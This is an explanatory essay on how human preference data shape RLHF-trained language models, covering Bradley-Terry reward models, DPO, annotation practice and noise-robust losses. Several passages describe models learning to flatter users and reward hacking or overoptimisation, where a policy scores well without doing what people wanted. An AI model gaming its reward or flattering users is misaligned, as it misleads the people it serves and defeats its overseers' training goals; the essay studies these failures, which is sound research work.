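# Human preference data as a lever in AI alignment: quality, composition and collection

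## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads a request and two possible answers, then picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to adjust the model so that it produces more answers like the ones people chose. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

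A language model needs this extra training because pretraining, its first and much longer stage of training, teaches it to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers usually begin to narrow the gap by paying people to write good answers for the model to imitate. But good answers are slow to write, and for some requests few people could write one at all. Judging answers is easier. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish to argue that someone who could write neither can still say which is better.

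The comparisons had a large effect on InstructGPT. Human judges preferred answers from its version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From a choice to a score

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained to imitate some human-written answers. Developers give it a prompt and have it generate two responses. An annotator picks the one they prefer, and that choice is the label. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair.

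The pairs then train a reward model. This is a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, a score for a given response to a given prompt. Annotators never supply such scores, only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

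$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If 73% of people prefer A, the score difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 95% majority gives about 2.9. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so adding five points to both leaves it unchanged.

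To find the scores, developers train the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair they compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, where *y_w* is the response the annotator chose and *y_l* the one the annotator rejected:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 73 choose A. If the reward model scores A higher by 1.0, the loss is 0.31 on each of the 73 majority labels and 1.31 on each of the 27 minority labels, for an average of 0.58. A gap of 2.0 reduces the loss on the majority labels but increases it much more on the minority labels, and the average rises to 0.67. With a gap of zero, the average is 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the gap matches the actual split, so training on many either-or choices produces graded scores.

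In practice, a pair seldom has 100 labels. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had one because of cost, so a reward model has to estimate the split from how people chose on similar pairs. It also has to combine everything that influenced those choices into a single number, including what Lambert lists as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and interface. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same gap of 1.0 to a 73–27 split whether everyone is somewhat unsure or two groups firmly want different things.

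### From scores to behaviour

The last step trains the policy, which is the usual name for the language model that will answer users. The aim is a high score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the frozen starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities they assign to responses differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

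The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. They also varied the strength of the penalty and asked people to judge the results. Past a certain point, further training against the reward model made the summaries worse, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

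The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much β matters. Under the ideal policy, the odds of producing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e raised to the power of the score difference divided by β. For a score difference of 1.0, which corresponds to the 73% majority, the odds grow 2.7 times when β = 1 and about 22,000 times when β = 0.1. The same majority can therefore become a mild tilt or a near-certainty depending on β, which the annotators don't choose.

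Two algorithms dominate this step, and they use the same pairs differently. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the annotators' choices shaped answers that no annotator had read. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which removes the separate reward model. The paper rearranges the exact solution so that a response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. With this score in the Bradley-Terry loss, the policy can be trained directly on the stored pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one,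 with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. PPO therefore depends on how well the reward model judges new text, which developers can test before they rely on it. DPO has no separate reward model to test, and in its basic form it learns only from responses already in the dataset.

### Three choices behind every dataset

Both algorithms treat the pairs as given, but someone had to choose the prompts, the responses to compare, the labelers and their instructions. Each choice affects the finished model differently.

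The choice of prompts determines which kinds of request the model gets guidance on. The InstructGPT reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI's customers supplied about 26,600 of them, and the annotators wrote the rest. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and over 96% of the data was in English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the finished model gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it went along with false premises because few training prompts contained any.

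What a model can learn from a label depends on which responses were compared. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries from many sources, including successive versions of their own model and the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, by their own account without a systematic plan for the mix. The mix affected how hard the summaries were to judge. When the researchers compared a summary from an early model with a human-written one, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single model already trained with RLHF, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

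The instructions given to annotators affect what a model learns. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarisation project in which OpenAI asked annotators only to make sure that summaries were accurate. Copied sentences are always accurate, and the annotators preferred summaries that lifted whole sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, a subtler problem that Ouyang and colleagues suspect came from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. They also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the final models, so the same two answers could be ranked differently at each stage.

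Three terms follow from these choices. *Composition* is the mix of prompts, responses and annotators in a preference dataset. *Quality* is how faithfully the labels record the judgment the developers set out to collect. Careless annotation lowers it, and ambiguous instructions can lower it even when annotators are careful. The *collection process* is everything that produces the labels, including recruitment, screening, instructions, the interface, checks and decisions about what to collect next. It also includes the answer scale. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows ties with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models, which forces a choice.

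A preference dataset can have high-quality labels but a narrow composition. If it covered only English requests for short stories, even impeccable labels would teach a model very little about how to answer a medical question in Tagalog.

### The labelling work

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test. Researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them on which passages were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. They also graded the candidates' written answers to delicate requests.

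Each contractor saw a prompt and between four and nine responses. The contractor rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so it is an efficient way to gather comparisons. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training comparisons too closely and predicted new ones less well.

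Researchers answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, but the contractors still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, that rate would mean about 84% of contractors sided with the majority on each one.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, draws on leaked OpenAI documents to describe a current operation in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, they read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. One instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

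In the middle stage, reviewers write down what they think the user meant, so a supervisor can check that guess separately from the rating. InstructGPT's annotators also had to guess what the user meant, but they guessed from the prompt alone and went straight on to judging the responses. Project Lily's reviewers have more context, since they may see a whole conversation and sometimes a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT. Giving them some of that context reduces users' privacy. OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal details, but acknowledges that the filter misses some. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

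Outsiders know about Project Lily mainly through a leak. Stanford CRFM, which grades AI companies on disclosure, gives OpenAI a zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* on disclosing where it gets new human-generated data. Lambert calls the collection of such data the most opaque part of modern training, and notes that nobody outside a company can check whether its model reflects the instructions its annotators received. Some labels may not be human judgments, since several contractors reviewing ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026).

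### The question and four answers

Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches wasted while the buyer works out what to ask for. Developers could spend that money on other things, which raises the question of whether collecting human data is the best use of their effort.

Calling preference data the *primary lever* means that, when the other parts of training are of a reasonable standard, effort spent on preference data improves the model's behaviour more than the same effort spent elsewhere. Showing that the data matter does not establish this, since a broken reward model or a badly set β also matters. The useful evidence comes from experiments that change either the data or the rest of training while holding the other fixed, and compare the gains.

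People hold four main views on how much AI alignment should rely on human preference data. Some would improve the data first, arguing that no algorithm can recover a judgment that the labels failed to capture. Others would focus on algorithms and reward models, which determine how much a policy gains from the comparisons it is trained on. A third group would replace most human comparisons with labels from AI models and automatic tests of correctness, keeping people for the cases that neither can handle. The most pessimistic view is that human judgment is too weak a foundation however well developers collect it, because people reward what looks good to them and increasingly cannot tell whether an advanced model's work is sound.

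## The case for putting preference data first

People who would improve the data first start from the order of the steps in RLHF. The labels come before the reward model and the policy, and both can only build on what the labels contain. The argument has four premises:

1. During RLHF, the policy learns what people want only through the labels.
2. No algorithm can recover what the labels never recorded.
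3. Stronger optimisation makes the policy reproduce the labels' errors more closely.
4. Researchers have worked mostly on algorithms, so data now offer cheaper gains.

Knowing how training works is enough to judge whether labels are the only channel and whether lost information stays lost. Experiments are needed to determine how far optimisation magnifies errors and where effort achieves more. Without the premise about effort, the argument shows only that data matter, not that they should come first.

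Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a version of this case in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They divide RLHF into human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They describe algorithm-centric researchers as improving the reward model and the policy while assuming that the feedback faithfully reflects what people want. These researchers seek theoretical guarantees and better reward functions, and they address reward hacking, where a policy finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Data-centric researchers examine whether the feedback is accurate and covers the full range of people's values. Their difficulties are bias, unreliable labels and the labour of collecting enough labels. Yeh and colleagues argue that a well-designed algorithm can still fail if its data are flawed. But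 they call algorithmic work crucial and their own approach complementary, so they don't go as far as making data the primary lever.

### What the labels record

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. An annotator who rejects a medical answer because the dose is wrong and one who rejects it because the tone is cold produce the same label. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), a report in The Verge on the training-data industry, calls such data a crude signal. Models tend to pick up easy tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point, instead of learning to check facts against reliable sources as developers hoped. If the chosen answers in a dataset were usually both more flattering and more accurate, the labels would be consistent with either habit.

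Two different accounts of what people want can predict the same labels on every pair in a dataset. An algorithm with nothing else to go on would then train the same policy whichever account was true. A better loss function would not help, because it would use the same pairs. A few new comparisons can help. For example, if annotators choose between blunt, correct answers and flattering, wrong ones, their choices show whether they favor correctness or flattery. Similarly, developers can begin to tell general uncertainty from a firm disagreement between two groups if they record who made each choice and ask the same people again. This is the strongest part of the case for putting data first, because a small change in collection can provide information that no change to the algorithm could.

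Some labels may contain less than one bit of information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether an annotator's response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

The argument depends, however, on the algorithm having nothing else to go on, and a language model has a great deal. Taking logarithms of the exact solution to the RLHF objective shows where the rest comes from:

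$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here *Z(x)* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The labels affect the policy through the score *r*. The first term comes from the starting model, π_ref, which has already learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people value, admire and resent. The reward model also starts as a pretrained language model, so pretraining influences how it extends the labels to new text.

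For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though its fine-tuning data was almost all in English. Annotators had given it very little guidance on requests in French, but it had seen French in pretraining, and that was apparently enough for it to apply some of what it had learned from the English examples.

Pretraining does not remove the need for labels, though. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a pretrained model also tends to reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its training text. Such a model may have learned good descriptions of honesty along with many examples of dishonesty, so it needs further training to determine which it follows. Comparisons or written principles can guide that training. For example, a developer who wants accuracy to count for more than flattery can state that in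 one sentence and train the model on it.

Some people who want better data would skip comparisons for this reason. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, urged AI companies to pay scholars and moralists from different traditions to write out how they would reason through hard cases. The post notes that companies already pay professionals for data on how to use PowerPoint. Such essays would record reasons, which a choice alone leaves out. The proposal supports spending on human data in general but weakens the case for preference pairs.

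The premise about lost information therefore holds only when information missing from the preference data is also missing from everything else the model learns from. That is probably true of some preferences, such as how much warmth a particular product's users like, or which of two sound explanations a beginner finds clearer. It is less likely to be true of more widely discussed preferences, such as not wanting to be lied to.

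### What optimisation does to an error

Suppose annotators choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this slight lean into a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, then under the exact solution that share rises to 14% when β = 1, 86% when β = 0.1 and 99.7% when β = 0.05, with the same lean in the labels each time.

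This arithmetic supports the claim that stronger optimisation fits errors more closely, but it also applies to good judgments. If annotators prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 80% of the time, accuracy adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to an answer's score, against 0.41 for flattery. Assuming the two scores add up, a blunt, accurate answer outscores a flattering, wrong one, and lowering β increases its advantage. Flattery decides between answers that are equally accurate, or whose accuracy the annotators could not judge. Optimisation therefore does the most damage where no other preference in the labels counteracts the error.

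The example also assumes systematic error. Labels that annotators flip by chance do not all push the policy in one direction, so they need separate treatment.

The summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues fits the premise in one respect, since training too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse. The experiment does not show that the labels caused this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two different problems under preference-data error. Annotators may favour long answers, or fluent answers that are wrong, and the reward model then learns their bias. The policy may also change so much during training that it produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the scores could then be wrong even if every label were right.

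Correcting the old labels would help with the bias but not with the reward model's errors on text unlike its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests reducing those errors by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. A larger β would also help, by keeping the policy's outputs closer to text similar to that data. So when heavy optimisation goes wrong, better data may fix the problem, but a developer has to find the cause first.

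### Proposals for better feedback

Yeh and colleagues make seven proposals, which cover how developers collect feedback, how they clean it and how they verify it.

Advocates of putting preference data first recommend varying the annotators, prompts and responses when collecting it. Developers should take responses from several models and vary how they sample them, because one model's most likely answers cover only a narrow range. They should also put the same prompts to people at regular intervals to detect changes in values, which a single round of collection cannot show. And they should test the labelling task itself. After relabelling part of a public Anthropic dataset, Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators answer "both are good" or "both are bad", so that they don't have to endorse one of two harmful responses.

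That last change shows how closely data and algorithms depend on each other. The basic Bradley-Terry loss needs a chosen response and a rejected one, so it cannot use the answer "both are bad". Researchers have to redesign the reward model before it can learn from the new labels. Yeh and colleagues make this point and give it as a reason for the two camps to work together.

For cleaning, they suggest training a committee of reward models and rechecking any label that conflicts with the committee's predictions. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, models trained on data cleaned this way did significantly better than those trained on the original data. This method should be good at catching isolated slips. It is less promising against a bias that most annotators share, because all the reward models will have learned the bias from the same labels, and their predictions will match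 it.

Yeh and colleagues also want developers to put quality before size, and to discard weak prompts and responses along with wrong labels. They cite a model that beat the original Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, after training on 5% of Alpaca's data, and models trained on 6,000 selected examples that outscored models trained on more than 50,000. These are large effects, but the examples in both cases were answers for a model to imitate, so they are weak evidence about preference pairs. Yeh and colleagues also cite a result that does involve preferences, in which researchers improved a model by adjusting β in DPO to filter out less informative pairs. Someone who favours work on algorithms could fairly cite that result too.

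The proposals for verification are the least specific. People should regularly audit AI-generated labels, and organisations should agree on standard checks for whether feedback is relevant, objective and complete, with each organisation adapting the checks to how it will use its model.

### Neglect and spending

Some evidence suggests that researchers neglect preference data. Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 20 to 50 full-time people work on the subject, which is very few given that every model trained with RLHF depends on preference data.

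The neglect of a problem does not by itself show that progress would be easy. Researchers may avoid a problem because it is hard, because they lack the money to hire hundreds of annotators, or because the work brings little prestige. *Feeding the machine* mentions a 2021 study in which Google researchers described data work as the most undervalued part of AI development. Of these reasons, only low prestige suggests that easy improvements remain. A topic with few published papers can also get plenty of attention inside companies.

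Companies spend heavily on human data. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge a rough figure of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two-thirds of that to its contractors. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Mercor's competitor Handshake has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI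 training, up from $550 million.

Much of this money buys something other than preference pairs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that Mercor, Handshake and similar firms now also build reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. They also sell rubrics, detailed lists of criteria for grading an answer. One rubric can take an expert ten hours or more, and *Feeding the machine* reports that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. Forbes put the six largest Chinese developers' spending with American data firms at about $500 million a year, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that the figure covers a broad category and that nobody has separated out the spending on environments.

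Developers disclose less about the ratings themselves. OpenAI's Project Lily and Anthropic's human review suggest that both companies still find people's judgments worth paying for in 2026, but this is weaker evidence than a measured improvement would be.

Spending on human data looks large or small depending on the cost it is compared with. The essay *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that human data for the later stages of training cost more than the additional computing power. But in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You finds that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as the whole industry's estimated data bill for 2025. The second comparison uses a company's total computing bill, which presumably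 covers research experiments and answering users as well as training.

Even a precise figure would show only how much developers value human data, whereas the data-first argument concerns what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose a model's quality grows as 4 ln *D* + ln *C*, where *D* is spending on data and *C* is spending on algorithms. An extra dollar adds 4/*D* if spent on data and 1/*C* if spent on algorithms. A sensible developer keeps moving money until these are equal, which happens when data take 80% of the budget. Data have then contributed a great deal, but an extra dollar does as much good spent on algorithms as on data. Data can be the primary lever only if developers currently spend too little on data or spend the money badly.

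There are signs that AI developers have been spending their data budgets badly. Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from a Chinese business news site. They run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset and comparing the results, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Because an ablation measures what a dataset adds, it is much better evidence of the data's value than a revenue figure.

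These buyers are also moving from labels to tasks, environments and automatic checks. People who put data first can reply that these have to be made carefully too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems with automatic tests, and 虎嗅网 reports that an audit of 138 of the problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.

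## The case for putting algorithms and reward models first

People who would put algorithms first expect labels to be imperfect. Even OpenAI's screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Some disagreement would remain however careful the labelers were, because some pairs of responses are close in quality. Correcting labels also costs money for every pair, whereas researchers can write a better loss function once and use it on every dataset. On this view, developers should accept the errors and choose a training method that works despite them.

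This works only if the training method has some basis for treating certain labels or scores as less reliable than others. That basis can be an assumption about how errors arise or extra information in the data.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

The simplest assumption is that chance flips a fixed share of the labels, ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse two ways to build this into DPO. Let *m* be the chosen response's DPO score minus the rejected one's, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss. The two alternatives are:

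$$\ell_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The conservative loss gives a weight of 1 − ε to the labeled preference and ε to its opposite. The robust loss subtracts the average effect of flipped labels, so over many noisy labels it averages out to the ordinary loss on correct labels.

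Each DPO update has a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* = σ(m) is the probability the policy currently gives to the label. The conservative loss lowers this weight by ε, and the robust loss raises it by ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 10%, the weights are:

| Probability the policy gives to the label | Ordinary DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.175 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
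| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.075 |

The pair in the bottom row is the doubtful one, since its label contradicts what the policy has learned so far. Surprisingly, the robust loss gives it more weight than ordinary DPO does. Each alternative changes every weight by the same amount, so neither treats this pair differently from the others.

The robust loss helps only by averaging over many similar pairs. Suppose response A is better in 100 similar pairs, and chance has flipped 10 of the labels. Ordinary DPO stops moving when the policy gives A a 90% probability, because the pushes from the 90 correct labels and the 10 flipped ones cancel at that point. The conservative loss stops at 82%. The robust loss keeps pushing towards 100%, as ordinary DPO would with correct labels. The conservative loss has the advantage of limiting how firmly the policy can memorise a single mistake, because its weight turns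 negative once the policy gives a label more than 90%.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of reviews, then flipped 40% of the labels. The classifier gave the trained model's reviews an average score of 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the conservative version and 0.99 with the robust version, which matched the score from training on correct labels. The researchers knew the flip rate and had removed near-ties, so the errors fitted the robust version's assumption exactly.

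They also used Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε, and 10% worked best. The robust loss, which needs no new labels, improved a Llama 2 model's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for the conservative loss.

Even with the right loss, noisy labels increase the amount of data needed. In theory, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with correct labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. Cutting the rate from 40% to 10% would therefore reduce the data needed to a sixteenth.

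People who put data first reply that real errors don't occur at one fixed rate. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong overall, but 70% of annotators choose a flattering, wrong answer on questions whose answers are hard to check. On those pairs, ordinary DPO would settle at a 70% probability for the wrong answer. The robust loss with ε at 10% would settle at 75%, because it treats the majority as correct and the minority as partly noise.

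Developers also have to choose a value for ε. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes a different loss, with a parameter that controls how heavily training weights different pairs. The default value worked well in the paper's experiments, but other datasets may need different values. To tune such a parameter, developers need a trustworthy measure of the result, which usually requires some judgments that are already reliable.

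### Estimating which annotators and labels to trust

A single flip rate treats a careful expert and a distracted contractor alike. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, describe a common remedy, which is to give each annotator *j* a reliability parameter, written here as *k_j*:

$$P_j(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(k_j\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)$$

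If A's score is higher by 1.0, an annotator with *k* = 1 chooses it 73% of the time and one with *k* = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. An annotator with *k* = 0 chooses at random. When training estimates each annotator's *k* along with the scores, reliable annotators' choices count for more. But a single *k* per annotator is crude, since someone may judge code well and medical advice badly. Liu and colleagues describe newer models that let reliability vary with the type of prompt.

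*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small table for each annotator, giving the chance that they will choose A, choose B or declare a tie for each possible correct answer. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the procedure estimates them from the votes, uses those estimates to calculate the tables, uses the tables to improve the estimates, and repeats. Suppose three annotators who are right 55% of the time choose A, and two who are right 90% of the time choose B. A majority vote picks A, but if the annotators' errors are independent and there are no ties, the odds are about 44 to 1 that B is the better answer.

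Their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), then drops the pairs it estimates to be ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. In the reported version, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets about 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and 10,461 comparisons. For a Llama 3 model trained with DPO, RGPO raised the win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an AI judge that corrects for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, re-estimating the labels alone raised the Llama model's win rate to 37.5%, while the new weights alone raised it only to 35.8%, so most of the gain came from changing the dataset.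 RGPO classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, and removed them, which someone who puts data first could fairly call data cleaning.

RGPO also depends on how the developer collected the data. It needs several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one, whereas most InstructGPT pairs had a single label. Huang and colleagues found few public datasets with repeated labels. In MultiPref, the estimates for annotators who had labelled very few pairs were unreliable. The other dataset they used, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so they used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. A developer can record identities during collection with almost no extra work, but may be unable to recover them later.

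Even with complete records, the procedure infers reliability from agreement, so if most annotators favour flattery, it will rate them as reliable and the few who don't as unreliable. It may also treat a minority with different values as careless. Liu and colleagues point out that developers first have to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's.

Other methods detect suspicious labels without information about who gave them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. One set contains responses with their human or AI labels, and the other contains responses with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is larger if the two responses differ in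 meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. Matching every item would force the reward model to fit the wrong labels too, so SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share and leaves out the items with the largest mismatch. For example, it would probably leave out a "harmful" label on a response that closely resembles many harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the training portions of three public datasets, but not the test portions. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error of a reward model's predictions from 0.083 to 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best competing noise-aware methods reached 0.066 and 0.062, so they gave most of the same improvement. Policies trained with the better reward models were also somewhat safer. A Qwen model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727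 to 0.745. These experiments used ratings of single responses, so they are less direct evidence about preference pairs.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when errors are systematic. If annotators consistently reward length, for example, the biased labels will be consistent with each other, and the method may discard the accurate labels that disagree with them.

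The share of labels to keep also depends on the error rate, which is hard to measure. An automatic check by Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data, while Chowdhury and colleagues found that an ε of 10% worked best on the same dataset. These figures may measure different things, because the check appears to have judged each response separately, and a poor response can still be the better of two. If both were flip rates, robust DPO would need about 20 times as many pairs at 39% as it would with correct labels, but 1.6 times as many at 10%.

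### Fresh responses and stored pairs

A training method can also change which responses a policy learns from. Offline training uses stored comparisons, while online training gets feedback on responses as the policy produces them. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the difference is in the source of the data, not the algorithm. DPO usually runs offline, but it can run online if a person, a reward model or an AI judge compares new responses during training.

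Fresh responses matter because stored pairs may not cover the behaviour that training produces. If no stored response admits uncertainty, the labels contain no direct evidence of whether people like such admissions, and DPO may make them more or less common as a side effect of other changes. Chowdhury and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the variance a feature can have under a trained policy by its variance in the starting model's responses. In their theory, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to this ratio. If the feature's variance in the starting responses is a hundredth as large, training may need a hundred times as many pairs, and if the feature never varies in those responses, no number of pairs is enough.

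A policy that generates new responses during training can explore such features, but those responses still have to be scored. PPO normally does this with a reward model trained on stored pairs. Liu and colleagues explain that high accuracy on those pairs is not enough, because optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the starting model mostly produces low-scoring responses, so the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves. This is why people who put data first want fresh labels as the policy drifts away from the stored pairs.

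A partial remedy that needs no new labels is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty from a response's score when the models disagree. A response with an average score of 2.0 and a disagreement of 1.5 would then rank below one with an average of 1.6 and a disagreement of 0.2. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting one model's mistake, but it also steers the policy away from good but unfamiliar responses, and it cannot correct for a mistake that all the models share.

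### How far to optimise

If every reward model is imperfect, developers need to know when to stop training against it. Measuring this with human labels would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of them, optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

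Simple formulas fit the curves well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let *a* and *b* be constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score *R* is then:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Best-of-*n* generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and RL here means PPO. The constant *b* determines how quickly the gains disappear. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *a*²/4*b*, so halving *b* doubles that peak. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from results for *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they increased *n* to 60,000.

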